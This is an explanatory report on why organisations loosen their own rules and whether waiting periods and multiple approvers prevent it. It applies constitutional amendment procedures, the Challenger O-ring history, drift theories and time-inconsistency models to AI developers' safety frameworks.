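# Why rules for AI systems get loosened, and whether waiting periods and multiple approvers prevent it

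## How a rule can be loosened, and what can stand in the way

Organisations write rules to bind their own later decisions, and they often loosen those rules once keeping them becomes burdensome. Loosening means any change that makes a rule less strict, whether through new wording, an exception, a new interpretation or a failure to enforce it. Many constitutions and charters therefore contain an amendment procedure, which sets conditions for changing the text, such as a waiting period or the consent of several bodies. This matters for AI because the companies that build the most capable systems wrote many of the rules that restrain them, and can rewrite those rules. Nobody has yet directly tested waiting periods or multiple approvers on AI rules, so the evidence comes from other institutions, theory, experiments and the record of AI rules that have changed.

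### One promise and four ways out of it

Suppose an AI developer has published this promise: "We will not release a new model until it has passed our biological-weapons test." The test measures whether the model would give an untrained person real help making such a weapon. A new model is ready, but the test is running three weeks late, and a rival has announced a launch for next Tuesday. The company's leaders believe, perhaps rightly, that their model would pass.

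A company can loosen a rule by rewriting its text, and a small edit may be enough. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things: scope, threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence. A company that has promised not to release a model that fails an outside laboratory's test could weaken that promise in any of these ways: apply it only to models above a certain size, lower the pass mark, have its own staff run the test, change "will not" to "aims not to", stop publishing the result, or replace the ban on release with a duty to monitor the model afterwards.

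They can also leave the rule's wording unchanged and grant an exception, such as a waiver signed by the chief executive for this model only. Some rules provide for this in an escape clause, which allows the company to relax the rule under stated conditions without amending it, for instance when a rival has already released a comparable model. If the rule has no such clause, a signed waiver still breaches it.

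A company can loosen a rule without a waiver by reinterpreting its words. It might decide that a "preview" for fifty thousand paying customers is not a "release", or that a model has "passed" a test once the first half of the results look good. Non-enforcement takes even less effort than reinterpretation or a waiver. The company releases the model before the required test is finished, and nobody inside or outside the company does anything about it.

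Suppose any change to the promise needs the board's approval and takes effect thirty days later. The text can no longer be changed in time for Tuesday's launch, but a waiver, a convenient reading or inaction could still let the launch go ahead, because none of them changes the wording. Each is a workaround when it is used to get the effect of an amendment without going through the amendment procedure. The procedure protects the text directly, but it guards against workarounds only indirectly, by keeping the old wording in print so that an employee, a journalist or a regulator can still point out that the launch conflicts with it.

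The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in a passage quoted in *Gradual institutional change* (2013), expect gradual change to emerge in these "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. A strict procedure may push change there. In *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, Böckenförde (2017) argues that the harder a constitution is to amend, the more likely judges are to adjust it by interpretation. He notes that Americans have formally amended theirs on only 16 occasions in 224 years, while the Supreme Court has often changed its reading of the text. He illustrates this tendency without measuring it, but a company that makes its promise very hard to rewrite may similarly end up with more waivers and more creative interpretations.

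### The forms of amendment friction

Amendment friction is any deliberate cost, delay or consent requirement placed on changing a rule. These are its main forms:

- A cooling period, also called a waiting period, is a fixed wait between proposing or approving a change and its taking effect. Its purpose is to let the pressure of the moment pass before the change becomes final.
- Multi-party approval requires several people or bodies to agree, so that whoever finds the rule most inconvenient cannot drop it alone. A person or body whose agreement is necessary is a veto player.
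- A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority within one body, which forces the majority to win over some of its opponents.
- Advance notice means publishing a proposed change before anyone decides on it, so that objections arrive while they can still affect the outcome.
- Published justification obliges whoever changes the rule to give reasons in public, which should deter changes that have no presentable reason.
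- Protection of the amendment procedure puts the procedure itself under conditions at least as strict as those it imposes, so that nobody can abolish the wait on Monday and rewrite the promise on Tuesday.

Constitutions offer the longest experience with all six. In Italy and Jamaica, parliament must pass the same amendment twice, with a set interval between the votes. Such intervals usually last about three months. The Netherlands holds a general election between the two votes, which delays the second vote and can change who casts it.

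In AI policy, "waiting period" can also mean a delay before using a new model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models, its most capable ones, to improve future AI. A cooling period, by contrast, delays changes to a rule. A company could have a 14-day wait without a cooling period, and unless something else protected the wait, the company could shorten it at will.

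How much a second approver adds depends on who holds the position and who can replace them. In *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, Tsebelis describes a Czech proposal to add a right to use firearms to the constitution. The amendment needed three-fifths of both houses. It passed the lower house easily but fell seven votes short in the Senate. Elections in 2018 and 2020 then helped reduce the Social Democrats from 25 Senate seats to three, and a second attempt passed both houses in 2021. Czech politicians had to wait for voters to change who held the veto, but a chief executive who can dismiss the safety officer whose signature a policy requires can change the approver without waiting for anyone else.

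Whether a vote reaches a supermajority can depend on whether the rule counts votes cast or all members. Böckenförde imagines a body of 100 members in which 60 vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The 60 are three-quarters of the votes cast, which satisfies a two-thirds rule that counts votes, but they fall short of the 67 needed under a rule that counts members. Similarly, if five of a company's nine directors join a board call arranged at short notice and all vote, a two-thirds majority is four directors if the rule counts votes cast and six if it counts the whole board.

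A justification, unlike notice, may come after a decision. South Africa requires a constitutional amendment to be published for public comment at least 30 days before it is introduced in parliament. California's law on frontier AI, as Zhu describes it, requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, by which time the change may already be in force. A company can also explain at length why it revised a policy and still leave readers to work out which promises changed. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every change from the previous version, gives readers that information. Sierra Leone's constitution has a cruder safeguard of the same kind. An act of parliament can alter the constitution only in express terms, so an amendment cannot be hidden in an ordinary bill.

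In Israel, the voting requirement that protects a rule is easier to change than the rule itself. Article 6 of the Basic Law on Jerusalem prohibits the transfer of authority to a foreign body, and since 2018 changing it has required the votes of 80 of the 120 members of parliament. But 61 members can change Article 7, which sets that requirement. As Tsebelis points out, those 61 could remove the requirement first and then amend Article 6. Chile avoids this problem because its constitution's chapter on amendments is among those that need two-thirds of each house to change, while other chapters need three-fifths.

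People can also follow a procedure in a way that defeats its purpose. Luxembourg used to require an election between announcing a constitutional revision and voting on it. Before each scheduled election, its parliament declared an intention to revise the constitution, sometimes naming many articles at once, whether or not it had any changes planned. As a result, virtually every new parliament was free to amend the constitution. A developer could similarly keep up a standing notice that every section of its policy is under review, so that the notice period would already have passed whenever it wanted to make a change.

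The forms can also substitute for one another. In Finland, a five-sixths majority can amend the constitution in a single session, while a two-thirds majority must win two votes with an election in between, so wider agreement allows a faster change. For the developer with the late test, an equivalent rule might impose a thirty-day wait on changes approved by a majority of the board, and waive it when every director agrees, including those from outside the company. The board could then act at once in a real emergency, but a single director's objection would keep it from skipping the wait to meet a launch date.

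### Erosion and correction

Loosening a rule does not always make it worse. Böckenförde warns that if a constitution is too hard to amend, necessary reforms fail and it loses its usefulness and legitimacy, but if it is too easy to amend, the government of the day can erode it. Governance erosion is repeated loosening that leaves a rule unable to serve the purpose its makers intended. Correction is loosening that repairs a fault in the rule. The test for telling them apart is whether the rule's makers would accept the change if they knew what is known now.

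Suppose the developer's scientists discover that the biological-weapons test fails any model that can recite an undergraduate textbook. The people who wrote the promise wanted to keep dangerous help off the market, so they would presumably agree to replace a test that does not measure it. Suppose instead that the only news is the rival's launch date. The same people would refuse to loosen the promise, because they knew when they wrote it that the company had rivals and that tests run late, and a promise to wait matters only when waiting has a downside.

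Other cases are less clear. Perhaps the rule's writers expected every rival to make the same promise, and none did. That changes little if they wanted to stop this particular model from doing harm, but it might well have changed their minds if they saw the promise as a first step towards a common industry standard. Asking the question doesn't settle such a dispute, but it makes clear that people are disagreeing about the rule's purpose.

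The people who wrote a company's rule are often the ones who now want to loosen it, and they may misremember what they intended, so what they wrote at the time is better evidence than what they say later. A committee must also compare each proposed change with the original rule. The people who wrote the rule might accept a preview for a hundred outside testers before the test ends. A committee that looks only at the latest version might then accept a thousand testers, and later fifty thousand, because each is a modest step from the one before.

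Outsiders have less evidence for judging why a rule was loosened. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some developers had made their commitments weaker or less specific between versions without a clear justification. They acknowledged that some of these changes may correct poorly calibrated commitments or affect only what a company discloses, not what it does. They concluded that without change logs, an outside observer can hardly tell adaptation from weakening. Friction does not separate the two either, because a thirty-day wait delays the repair of a broken test as long as it delays the weakening of a rule to keep up with a rival.

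### Three layers of rules for AI systems

The promise in the example belongs to the layer of company frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and models that act autonomously.

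Many of their provisions are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated measure, such as tightening security around a model or delaying its release, if the model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Many of these measures are voluntary. The report notes that this may make frameworks easier to adapt, but also that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. Developers also expect to revise their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists periodic updating, with protocols for how to do it, among the features that frameworks share.

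Instructions and specifications form another layer, which governs what the model does. A specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, describes how a model should behave, and developers use it in training. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives at the start of a conversation. Because it is ordinary text, an employee with the right access can rewrite it in minutes unless the company has made changes harder. All four routes of loosening exist here too. One peculiarity is that a developer can leave a sentence of the specification unchanged and train the model towards a laxer reading of it.

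The remaining layer is law, which includes California's statute, South Korea's Basic Act on AI, and the European Union's AI rules, which a Code of Practice for general-purpose models supplements. Legislators usually change a statute by public vote, so the change involves notice and several approvers. Regulators can still loosen a statute by interpreting it narrowly or not acting on breaches.

The law also relies on documents that companies write themselves. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European code requires its signatories to maintain one and send each update to the EU's AI Office. When a developer rewrites a promise in its framework, it can therefore change, without a vote by legislators, what a regulator can hold it to.

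## Why inconvenient rules loosen: case studies of organisations and institutions

Some of the most detailed accounts of how rules loosen come from a space agency, an air force and a ferry company. Few of the people involved set out to weaken anything. The explanations differ on whether those people noticed what they were doing. This matters because a waiting period or a second signature can only affect a change that somebody recognises as one.

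### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how both organisations came to treat burnt rings as normal.

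In a 1977 pressure test, before the first flight, the joint opened slightly where Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at the NASA centre that oversaw the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, although it admitted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

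On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. By December 1982, further tests had persuaded managers that they could not count on the backup ring, so they reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. This conflicted with a programme rule requiring backups. NASA left both the joint and the rule unchanged, and an official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers later told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

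In February 1984, gas damaged sealing rings in two joints on one space shuttle flight. Engineers calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Because of this margin of about 5 per cent, NASA accepted that rings might burn on later flights, even though the design had ruled out such damage.

The damage then exceeded the allowance. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past the primary ring in a joint between booster segments, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable. In April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The secondary ring held, but gas had eroded it too.

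NASA responded with a real restriction, a "launch constraint". Under its own definition, a constraint stood until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. The second condition allowed flights to go ahead without a fix. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had both imposed the constraint and had the authority to waive it, and he waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged him to "address" the latest damage at each review, by checking whether it was within past experience. But past experience now included all the earlier burnt rings, so each safe return made the next flight easier to approve.

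In December 1985 Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster motors, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though nobody had solved it. When the presidential commission investigating the Challenger accident asked the engineer who had drafted the request why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, the system listed the problem as closed, so the shuttle flew without even a recorded waiver. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, said the listing was a clerical error.

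In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) named this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people become so used to departures from a norm that they stop seeing them as departures. On Vaughan's account, there was no single moment of wrongdoing. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, says she set out to refute the explanation that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. She argued that engineers looked at each anomaly, made a repair or a calculation, and compared the result with the last flight they had approved. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

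Vaughan also describes structural secrecy, in which an organisation's division into levels and specialities can keep knowledge from the people who need it without anyone trying to hide it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) describes knowledge dispersed into silos and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results. For NASA's flight reviews after the cold launch of January 1985, for example, the booster project prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. By the time it reached headquarters, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Headquarters did not learn of the launch constraint through these reviews either. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know the recent history of the rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed launching in the cold. It also found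 that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about the cold on the eve of the launch.

NASA had multi-party approval in several tiers, and it failed. The upper tiers based their decisions on summaries from the people seeking approval. An AI company that needs board approval to weaken a safety rule could have the same problem if the board sees only the product team's slides.

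The record fits Vaughan's account only in part, because some people never came to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, and said so, but "not to the right people". The closer Vaughan's account is to the truth, the less a cooling period could have helped, because people who see nothing unusual will use an extra month to confirm their view. Boisjoly and Ebeling, however, might have used it to reach somebody who had the power to stop the flights and was obliged to listen.

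### Drift in ordinary work

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, wanted to explain why accident investigators so often find that people had been breaking rules for years. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described work as movement within three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers push these variations towards lower cost and workers push them towards less effort, so the work tends to migrate towards the safety boundary.

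That boundary is also the hardest one to see. An accountant can tell when money is running out, and workers can tell when they are exhausted. But hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, and when one lapses, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens. Suppose the AI developer from the earlier example both tests its models for help with biological weapons and monitors how customers use them. The testing team might decide it is safe to shorten its tests because monitoring will catch whatever they miss, while the monitoring team decides it is safe to cut staff because every model has passed the tests.

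Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. Different people had made decisions about passenger numbers, lorry loads, timetables and docking procedures, each trying to save money or time in their own part of the business. None of them could see how the decisions combined. He concluded that if one particular mistake had not triggered the accident, another would very likely have done so later.

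Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to adapt to a wider margin and use up the extra room, and a campaign counters cost pressure only while somebody keeps it going. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. By his argument, a stricter promise alone would not reduce the daily pressure on an AI company's staff.

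*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's model into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift he described. The simulation shows that the pressures in his model are enough to produce drift, but not how often they do so in real organisations.

The organisational theorist Scott Snook studied a case in which several groups had separately drifted from written procedure. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and controllers in a radar plane were responsible for tracking all aircraft in it. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook called the underlying process practical drift, which he defined as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure" (quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*).

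One written rule required fighters to sweep the zone for enemies before any other allied aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that allied helicopters were given an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone. Nobody told the F-15 pilots about the exception, so they entered the zone believing that any helicopter they met there would be hostile.

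The controllers had also developed a habit of skipping a handover for helicopters. Normally, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and passed them to a colleague when they entered it. Leveson and colleagues think the controllers probably found it inefficient to transfer a helicopter twice when it would spend only a few minutes just inside the boundary. The controllers also had no written guidance on helicopters. The shortcut seemed safe until the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone and the controller responsible for that area did not know they were there.

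As a further safeguard, pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the radar plane, who had the authority to stop an attack. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, cites a member of the original investigation who said that such calls "may not have been common practice". About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off an interception. A senior officer then repeated the reporting requirement aloud, but the reminder evidently did not restore the practice.

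Snook argues that local habits do little harm while groups rarely depend on one another, but become dangerous when the groups suddenly have to work together, because each assumes that the others are following the written rules. He attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which had kept the two controllers from sitting in their usual places. Leveson and colleagues disagree, and say that controllers routinely skipped the handover even when they sat side by side. If they are right, repairing the terminal would not have made controllers follow the rule.

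### Rules that change while their text stays the same

Political scientists have studied slower changes in laws and public programmes. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) describe several ways an institution can be transformed without a sudden break.

- Displacement means that new rules replace old ones. In China from the late 1970s, contracts with individual households spread from one area to another until they had replaced collective farming.
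- Layering means that lawmakers add new rules beside the old ones. The US Congress created tax-favoured individual retirement accounts in 1974 and left the public pension in place, but savers who rely on private accounts may have less reason to defend the public scheme.
- Conversion means that people turn an existing rule to a new purpose. American courts applied the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress had aimed mainly at business monopolies, to strikes and boycotts by trade unions.
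- Drift means that a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress then left it there for more than fifteen years while prices rose.

"Drift" here means almost the opposite of what it means in Rasmussen and Snook, where practice moved away from a rule. Employers can follow the minimum-wage rule exactly, and it still requires less of them every year.

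Jacob Hacker developed this idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), a study of American social policy. He observed that most of the large public programmes had survived attempts to cut them. But they protected people from a shrinking share of the risks they faced, because jobs, families and employers' benefits had changed and the programmes had not kept up. Opponents could get much of what they wanted by blocking updates, without winning a vote on repeal. Blocking is fairly easy in a political system where many actors can veto a change.

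Mahoney and Thelen generalise the point. They expect opponents of a rule to use layering or drift where its defenders hold strong vetoes, and displacement or conversion where vetoes are weaker. They illustrate the theory with examples, but nobody has established how well it predicts. It still suggests a weakness in multi-party approval. Suppose an AI developer's promise applies only to models above a certain size, and better training methods then allow smaller models to do the same dangerous things. The promise covers less of the danger each year, even though nobody has edited it. If every change needs the consent of several parties, any one of them can block an update that would fix this.

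### Rules for display

The explanations so far assume that the organisation once followed its rule. John Meyer and Brian Rowan questioned this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. A hospital, school or company without the usual departments and policies looks negligent, and may lose funding or public trust. When the official structure suits the actual work badly, the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In schools, one of their main examples, authorities carefully control who counts as a qualified teacher and which grade a pupil belongs to, but seldom inspect lessons.

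The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson took the idea further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), drawing largely on Swedish public bodies. Such organisations face conflicting demands. A council may have to please some residents who want lower spending and others who want better services. Brunsson argued that it can satisfy some of them with talk, others with decisions and others with action, and that the three need not agree. A strongly worded policy may even make it easier to act against the policy, because those who wanted it feel heard.

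A rule that nobody ever followed has not eroded, which makes loosening harder to measure. If an AI company weakens a published commitment to match what it already does, the text becomes less strict but the company's behaviour does not change. Whether that counts as a loss depends partly on whether outsiders could have used the old wording to force the company to change.

### A daily cost and an invisible benefit

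In most of these accounts, the burden of a rule is easier to see than its benefit. The burden falls every day on people who can describe it precisely, such as a controller with two extra handovers to make or a booster manager with a launch due next week. The benefit is an accident that does not happen, so nobody can identify the flight that would have crashed or the passengers who would have died. Somebody asking for an exception can therefore cite a date and a price, which are more definite than the possible accident cited by somebody defending the rule. The AI developer knows how many customers it would lose through a three-week delay, but if its test prevents an attack, it will probably never find out.

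Success makes the imbalance worse, because it looks like evidence that the rule was unnecessary. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn seems to justify another. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission, and NASA could have learned little about the risk from the 24 safe missions before it. If every mission had carried an independent 1-in-25 risk of disaster, which almost anyone would call intolerable, the chance of 24 safe missions in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. With a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been 79 per cent.

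People can make this error without being short-sighted, although present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, would make it more tempting. The imbalance fits the political cases less well. Workers on the minimum wage know what inflation has cost them, but they lack enough votes in Congress. Decoupling also has a different source, because a rule adopted for show wins outside approval immediately.

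### What cases of disaster cannot show

Vaughan, Rasmussen and Snook all worked backwards from catastrophes. That method can show in detail how a rule gave way, but not how often loosening does harm. For example, 960 of 1,000 organisations might loosen their safety rules, and ten of those 960 might have a major accident. Investigators who studied only the accidents would find loosened rules every time, even though only about 1 per cent of the organisations that loosened their rules had an accident. The 40 strict organisations might have none, but a group that small would probably have none even if strictness made no difference.

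NASA made the same kind of mistake on the night before the Challenger launch. Managers looked for a link between cold weather and O-ring damage, but compared only the flights with damage. Those flights had taken place across a wide range of temperatures, so there seemed to be no pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder, but only three incidents in the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer.

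Two safety researchers have challenged theories of drift. Sidney Dekker, quoted in the overview *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argues that people may depart from procedure as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. Investigators who know that an accident happened will find the departures and treat them as causes. Erik Hollnagel goes further and says that variation in people's work normally leads to "a drift to success", as they learn to handle situations that the rule's writers did not foresee. The overview replies that broken procedures are only one part of drift, which also includes changes in how people perceive risk. That is a fair answer to Dekker, but it makes drift harder to measure, because investigators can count skipped steps more easily than shifts in perception.

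The disaster cases also contain some support for Hollnagel. Before the shootdown over Iraq, the leader of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight schedules, which he did not receive under the normal procedure. This departure from routine made his pilots safer. But Leveson and colleagues report that it also inadvertently misled the operation's commander, who flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron received them.

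Stricter checks can also do harm. NASA tested the shuttle's O-ring seals by forcing air into the joints, and over time it raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The air blew holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring problems rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first pressure increase, and to 88 per cent after the second. Other things changed between those flights, so the figures alone do not prove that higher pressure caused the damage, but Thiokol and NASA witnesses accepted that it could contribute.

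Some researchers have studied departures from rules in everyday work rather than in accidents. Rasmussen cites studies of nuclear power operators, who repeatedly modify their instructions even though they work under unusually tight procedures. He considered many of their violations quite rational, given their workload and the time available. He also pointed out that civil servants who want to bring an office to a halt follow every rule exactly.

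*On Error Management* (2000), by the University of Texas psychologist Robert Helmreich, reports on a programme that placed observers in airline cockpits during ordinary flights. The observers recorded deliberate departures from procedure more often than any other type of error, and very few of these departures had any consequences. This supports Dekker's view that such departures are a normal part of safe work. However, an observer on a single flight cannot tell whether a crew's habits are getting looser from year to year, which is the change that the normalisation of deviance describes.

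Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested the mechanism more directly in an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to decide whether a simulated Mars rover should keep driving when a storm might damage it. Participants who had learned of earlier narrow escapes chose to drive on more often than those who had not. They apparently took the escapes as reassurance, much as NASA did with its damaged rings. Hindsight cannot explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the information. But the participants were playing a game in which they had no rule to amend and no colleagues who could object.

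Studies of gradual institutional change usually select institutions that changed, which biases their samples. Rules that stayed strict for decades get less attention, as do exceptions that were granted once and never repeated. To estimate how often loosening does harm, researchers would have to choose a set of rules when they are adopted and follow all of them, whether or not they loosen. They would also need to record near misses, because disasters are too rare to show within a few years which exceptions are dangerous.

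## What formal models say about delay and multiple approvers

Case studies show how a particular rule was loosened, but not what a waiting period or a second approver would have changed. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied that question with models that describe people by a few goals and probabilities and derive how they would act. These models leave out a great deal. They are useful mainly because they separate impatience from conflict of interest, two reasons for loosening a rule that are hard to tell apart in practice. A waiting period can correct impatience, but it does little to stop a decision-maker who gains from a change that harms other people.

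### Plans that stop being best

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains time inconsistency, in which the best plan at the outset is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody's goals have changed and nothing unexpected has happened. It uses the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government pays for dams it never wanted. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less.

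In the simplest version of the model, people act first, based on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government chooses, those actions can't be changed, so it picks whatever policy is best from then on. This choice can differ from its original plan, which also took into account how expectations of the policy would affect what people did first.

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Suppose, for illustration, that unemployment is 5 per cent when people predict inflation correctly, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. The government wants to minimize the square of the inflation rate plus eight times the unemployment rate. If it promises zero inflation and keeps its promise, the total is 40. If people believe the promise and the government creates 2 per cent inflation instead, unemployment falls to 4 per cent and the total to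 36, so the government is tempted to break its promise. But people who understand the temptation will expect 2 per cent inflation. Unemployment then stays at 5 per cent with inflation at 2 per cent, and the total is 44, which is worse than the 40 the government would have had if it had been unable to break its promise.

Kydland and Prescott emphasised that the problem is "not due to myopia", because the policymakers in their model consider the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict between groups. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this work.

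"Rules Rather than Discretion" suggests making policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass rules that take effect only after two years. In the inflation example, the delay works because the government gains only by surprising people, and nobody can be surprised by a change announced two years ahead. The delay would help less in the flood plain example, because the houses would still be there two years later.

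If an AI developer's engineers expect the company to relax its safety promise once an expensive model is finished, they have less reason to build in safeguards early. The finished model may then fail its safety test, and a thirty-day wait would leave the company with the same unsafe model and the same reason to relax the promise. A wait would do more if the company wanted to launch before a rival could respond, since a month's public notice would give the rival time to prepare.

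### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain self-binding, the deliberate restriction of one's own later choices. "Ulysses Revisited", the opening chapter of his *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), explains that people may want protection against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency, which can come from present bias or from the kind of strategic problem that Kydland and Prescott described. People can protect themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, making it available only after a delay, or avoiding learning that it exists.

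Many writers have described constitutions as self-binding on a larger scale. Elster's book quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. But Elster came to doubt the comparison, because the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, such as their political opponents and later generations. Similarly, executives who inherit an AI company's safety policy may never have agreed to it.

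*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis from York University in Canada, calls this the "binding-others problem" and pairs it with a "non-bindingness problem", which is that people who bind themselves can often release themselves. The thesis argues that both objections rest on a mistaken idea of commitment, since whether people are committed is often outside their control. Whether a company is committed depends on whether anyone else can hold it to its promise. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks what takes the place of Ulysses's ropes in a constitution, and why a popular president would obey limits that block what he wants. A company's board can likewise choose whether to obey its own policy whenever that policy becomes inconvenient.

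The earlier decision may not deserve to win. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) recalls asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A company might write a drastic promise in the week after a scandal and revise it calmly a year later. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines a traditional view in which the order is reversed, and people bind themselves in a "cold" moment to prevent "hot" decisions later. With a waiting period, the crew would not have to decide which Ulysses was right. They could untie him if he still wanted to be free a month later, when the ship was well past the Sirens.

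### How a wait changes the decision

Suppose the developer whose biological-weapons test is late can gain 10 units by loosening its promise, perhaps from launching on time, but the change will later cause 15 units of harm. The change is harmful on balance, but the developer has a present bias and counts anything that happens later at half its value.

If the change takes effect at once, the developer compares a gain of 10 with a harm that feels like 7.5, so it loosens the promise. If the change takes effect only after a wait, the gain also lies in the future and feels like 5. The harm still feels like 7.5, so the developer keeps the promise. The wait removes the advantage the gain had from arriving first, without making the developer more patient.

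Suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the harm and the public bears the rest. The developer's share is 3 units, which feels like 1.5. The developer loosens the promise whether the change is immediate or comes after a wait, because 10 and 5 are both more than 1.5. A longer wait would not help, so keeping the promise requires an approver who counts the harm to everybody.

| Who decides | Change takes effect at once | Change takes effect after a wait |
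|---|---|---|
| Impatient developer that bears all the harm | 10 against 7.5: loosens | 5 against 7.5: keeps the promise |
| Impatient developer that bears a fifth of the harm | 10 against 1.5: loosens | 5 against 1.5: loosens |
| Patient approver who counts all the harm | 10 against 15: refuses | 10 against 15: refuses |

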